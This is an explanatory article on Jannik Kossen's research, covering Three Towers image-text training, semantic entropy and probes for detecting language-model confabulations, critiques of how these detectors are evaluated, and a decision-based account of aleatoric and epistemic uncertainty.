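At Google, Kossen worked on how to build prior training into a new model. *Three Towers* (Kossen, Collier and colleagues, 2023), to which he and Mark Collier contributed equally, deals with models that connect images and text. Such a model normally has two networks, or towers, one for images and one for captions. Each tower turns its input into a vector, and training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

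An image classifier already trained on labelled pictures contains useful knowledge. An existing method, LiT ("locked-image text tuning"), uses such a classifier as the image tower and freezes it, so only the text tower learns and the image tower can't gain anything the classifier missed. Three Towers instead trains a new image tower and keeps the frozen classifier beside it as a third tower. The loss is the average of three terms, which align images with text, images with the third tower, and text with the third tower. The image tower can therefore learn from both the classifier and the captions. The third tower isn't needed after training, so using the model takes no more computation than using one trained without it.

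The results depended on whether the classifier was trained on ImageNet-21k, which is public; JFT, a much larger Google collection; or Places365, which contains only pictures of places. The scores are percentages.

| Test and classifier data | No classifier | LiT | Three Towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the caption for a Flickr photo, JFT | 85.0 | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| Classifying images, ImageNet-21k | 68.4 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
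| Classifying images, JFT | 68.4 | 77.4 | 72.4 |
| All tasks, Places365 | 47.5 | 29.4 | 49.3 |

Three Towers was better at matching images with captions in nearly every comparison. LiT was better at classification when its classifier was strong and had learned the right categories. ImageNet-21k has hundreds of bird species but no makes of car, and with a classifier trained on it, LiT scored 83% on birds against 65% for Three Towers, but only 42% on cars against 85%. With a classifier trained on JFT, LiT kept a clear lead in classification, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. LiT also takes less compute to train. It is therefore the better choice for classification when the classifier covers what the model will need, while Three Towers is safer when it may not.

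## How can a language model's uncertainty reveal a made-up answer?

A classifier gives a probability for each possible label, so its uncertainty is easy to measure. A model that writes free text gives probabilities for strings of words, and many strings can express the same answer. If the model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", the split looks like uncertainty even though both strings give the same answer.

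In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. Kossen later joined them to develop their measure, semantic entropy, for the 2024 *Nature* paper. He then led work on reducing the computation that semantic entropy requires.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that change when someone repeats the question. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post accompanying the *Nature* paper, explains that the team wanted a narrower term than "hallucination" because that word has come to cover almost every kind of error, and different errors may have different causes.

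### From ten answers to one number

The method begins by sampling several answers to the same question, typically ten. It then groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A smaller language model checks this with the question attached, since "Paris" on its own entails nothing. The method adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group *c* to get *p*(*c*), and computes

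semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*)

where the sum runs over the groups. A simpler version uses each group's share of the sampled answers as its probability. Suppose someone asks for the birthplace of a little-known painter, and the model gives ten answers, all worded differently:

| Ten answers | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten mean Lyon | 2.30 | 0 |
| Six mean Lyon, three Marseille, one Nice | 2.30 | 0.90 |

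Each wording has a share of one tenth, so the entropy over wordings is ln 10, or 2.30, in both cases. In the first case all the wordings have the same meaning, so the semantic entropy is zero. In the second case the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. The first result shows only that the model keeps answering that the painter came from Lyon, which could still be wrong.

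Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping step by labelling 300 answers by hand. The automatic judgements were right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on CoQA, a second set of questions. Grouping adds little computation because the model that does it is small. Most of the computation goes into generating the extra answers.

Ten answers can also miss some possible meanings. A meaning with a 5% probability has about a 60% chance of not appearing, so the measured entropy tends to be too low. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) introduces a Bayesian estimate that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same detection performance.

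### The *Nature* paper

Kossen shares lead authorship of the *Nature* paper with Farquhar and Kuhn, according to the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of AI*. The team tested semantic entropy on questions from Google searches, biomedical questions and mathematical word problems, using models that included Llama 2. Semantic entropy was much better than earlier methods at predicting which questions a model would get wrong. The team also used it to identify individual claims likely to be false in short biographies written by ChatGPT.

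Semantic entropy needs no examples of right and wrong answers, so it can be used on a new subject without retraining. It requires several times the usual computation. Gal considered the extra computation small where reliability matters, but it is a lot for a service that answers millions of routine questions.

### Semantic entropy probes

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) put the extra computation for sampling at five to ten times that of a single answer. They tried to avoid sampling by reading the model's uncertainty from its hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at each layer for each token. Kossen, who shares first authorship with Jiatong Han and Muhammed Razzak, had the idea and wrote the paper. Han wrote the code and ran all the experiments, with Kossen and Razzak as mentors.

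To train a probe, the team had the model write its most likely answer to a question and saved the hidden state at the last token. They then sampled ten more answers and calculated their semantic entropy. They repeated this for many questions and split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the threshold that kept the values within each group closest together. The probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into the probability that the entropy is high.

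Neither training nor using the probe requires known correct answers. Once trained, the probe needs the model to generate only one answer. A second version needs none, because it reads the model's hidden state at the end of the question, so a system could decline to answer before writing anything.

One experiment tested whether the probe tracked uncertainty. The team gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions with passages that contained the answers. With the passages, accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training had included no such passages.

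The team also compared their semantic entropy probes with accuracy probes, which learn from labels marking each answer as correct or incorrect. The usual score for such comparisons is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On familiar tasks, the two kinds of probe did about equally well, and neither led by as much as 0.03 on average. On tasks not in the training data, semantic entropy probes led by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

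Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to predict from its hidden state than whether its answer is correct, because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world. A probe trained to predict accuracy may also learn which subjects the model is bad at, which helps little when the subjects change.

The probes did not match full semantic entropy, however. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) gives these AUROC scores for a newer small model, Llama 3.2 3B:

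| Questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Biomedical research | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Medicine | 0.69 | 0.63 |

On trivia, the probe gives up a large part of the benefit in return for the lower cost.

### Errors that the model repeats

Farquhar acknowledged the main limitation when the *Nature* paper came out: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it every time, which gives a semantic entropy of zero.

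*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scored an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. This was little better than guessing, while probes reading the model's internal activations scored between 0.77 and 0.92. Wrong answers had higher semantic entropy on average, but the difference was too small to be useful.

Models can also give consistent but made-up answers to ordinary questions. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the share of hallucinated cases in which every sampled answer had the same meaning ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. Token probabilities can help detect these hallucinations, since a model may repeat the same meaning while giving its words fairly low probabilities. In these cases, typical token uncertainty was higher for hallucinations than for sound answers on six of seven datasets.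 But between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations had lower token uncertainty than the typical sound answer, so checking both meaning and token probabilities still leaves many errors undetected.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes another approach, training models to give more varied answers so that entropy becomes a better sign of error. Accuracy stayed roughly stable overall, though some versions of the training reduced it on trivia.

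The term "confabulation" has also become confusing. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it only for questions that a model gets wrong however they are worded, which is nearly the opposite of how the Oxford team uses it.

### Scoring and answer length

To test a detector, researchers must first decide which answers are wrong. Many use ROUGE, a score based on the words an answer shares with a reference answer. With ROUGE, a correct answer can be marked wrong just because it is long. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE with a language model acting as judge, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In a sample chosen to include many cases where the two disagreed, human reviewers agreed with the judge far more often than with ROUGE.

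Some detectors looked much worse under the judge. The AUROC of perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for Mistral on one dataset. Semantic entropy was the most stable method, with its average going from 0.75 to 0.76 for Llama and from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral. The criticism applies only partly to Kossen's probe paper, which used GPT-4 to judge sentence-length answers and a word-overlap score for short ones.

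The second criticism is that wrong answers tend to be longer, so a detector might be doing little more than measuring length. These are average AUROC scores over three datasets, with the language model as judge:

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Average length of the sampled answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |

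Semantic entropy beats length on average, but on Mistral it leads the average length of the same samples by only 0.02, a small gain for the extra work of grouping answers by meaning. Perplexity, which needs only one answer, did slightly better than semantic entropy on Llama but much worse on Mistral. For short answers, semantic entropy is therefore useful more for its consistency across models than for any large advantage over simple methods.

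### Long answers

Grouping by meaning works best when an answer makes a single claim. Two accurate biographies may mention different facts, so that neither entails the other and the model looks uncertain. Researchers can split a text into separate claims and test each one, but this multiplies the computation required.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations as the model writes them. To label the training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet look up each item on the web. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. Of their two probes, the simpler one leaves the model unchanged, while the LoRA probe adds a small number of trainable weights to it. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama-3.3-70B.

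| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

These results weaken the case for using semantic entropy as a probe's training target. The new probes were trained on labels of factual support, yet they worked on kinds of medical and mathematical questions they had not been trained on. The accuracy probes in Kossen's paper may have generalised badly because their training data were too narrow. But Obeso and colleagues did not test semantic entropy probes, so the comparison is indirect. Unlike a probe, semantic entropy can also be used on a model whose internal activations are not public.

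Even the best probes are not ready for general use. In long text, they detected only about 70% of made-up items when the threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of genuine ones. In a test on short factual questions, using a probe to stop doubtful answers meaningfully reduced errors only when it also stopped about half the correct answers. The labels are also imperfect. The labelling system found 81% of errors planted in Wikipedia passages and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

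### Extensions that Kossen co-authored

Kossen is second author of the 2024 paper on kernel language entropy, a method that replaces semantic entropy's all-or-nothing grouping of answers with degrees of similarity. "Lyon" and "near Lyon" can count as closer than "Lyon" and "Tokyo". The method puts the similarities between answers in a matrix and computes an entropy from its eigenvalues. It includes semantic entropy as a special case and detected errors better than semantic entropy on several datasets and models.

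Kossen also contributed to work led by Andrew Jesson (2024) on estimating how often a model will hallucinate when it learns a task from examples in its prompt. Jesson's team assumes that a hidden rule produced the examples, and counts an answer as a hallucination if it is unlikely under that rule. Their method estimates the hallucination rate from examples the model generates and their probabilities.

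In work led by Benedict Tjandra (2024), the team trained models to decline questions on which their semantic entropy was high. The method matched or outperformed earlier training methods and didn't need correct answers as labels.

Jahan Penny-Dimri, Kossen and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on questions from the UK's membership examination in obstetrics and gynaecology. It had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. The score rose to 0.97 in a validation by clinical experts. However, the automatic grouping of answers by meaning succeeded in only 30% of cases, which matters for clinical use because a small difference in wording can change the treatment.

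### Noise and lack of knowledge

Machine-learning researchers often distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and remains however much data a model has, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster. The forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, but whether it will rain is still uncertain, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. If the forecaster estimates a 20% chance from little data, the estimate may be doubtful, and that doubt is epistemic uncertainty.

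It is not obvious whether semantic entropy measures aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes it as aleatoric, but Kossen's probe paper suggests that the uncertainty may come from a failure to gather relevant facts, which sounds epistemic.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), which Kossen co-authored and which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, argues that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic is a problem. Researchers use these two words for many quantities that can differ from one another, including the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data and the uncertainty a model would have left after unlimited training.

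A popular formula defines total uncertainty as the entropy of a model's overall prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the predictions made under each possible setting of the model's parameters, and the epistemic part is the remainder. If a model treats every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally plausible for a coin, the total is ln 2, or 0.69, of which 0.50 is aleatoric and 0.19 is epistemic. But enough tosses will remove all 0.69 if the coin has two heads, and none of it if the coin is fair. The 0.19 is only the model's estimate of how much uncertainty more tosses could remove, and it is far from the correct value for either coin.

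The proposed definition starts from a decision and the loss that follows from each possible outcome. Uncertainty is the loss that someone expects from the best available action, given what they believe. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, and the loss is 1 for unnecessary treatment and 10 for a missed case. Treating has an expected loss of 0.8 and not treating has one of 2, so the uncertainty is 0.8. If the loss for a missed case is only 2, not treating becomes the better choice and the uncertainty falls to 0.4, although the probability of pneumonia is the same. Entropy is the special case for the logarithmic loss used earlier for the X-rays, and variance is the special case for squared error.

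On this account, the reducible part of uncertainty is the average drop in expected loss that new data would bring. It depends on which data someone collects and how the model learns from them. Since nobody has unlimited data, the authors recommend estimating the drop that a realistic amount would bring.

This also helps explain why the "epistemic" remainder in the popular formula is often useful for choosing which training data to label, even though it can be a poor estimate of what a model will eventually learn. The authors suggest that it is better at estimating how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next label, which matters more when the budget covers only a few labels.

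They also insist that a model's uncertainty differs from its accuracy, which only a comparison with outside evidence can establish. A model that gives the same wrong birthplace for the painter ten times is certain by any of these measures, so the answer still has to be checked against another source.
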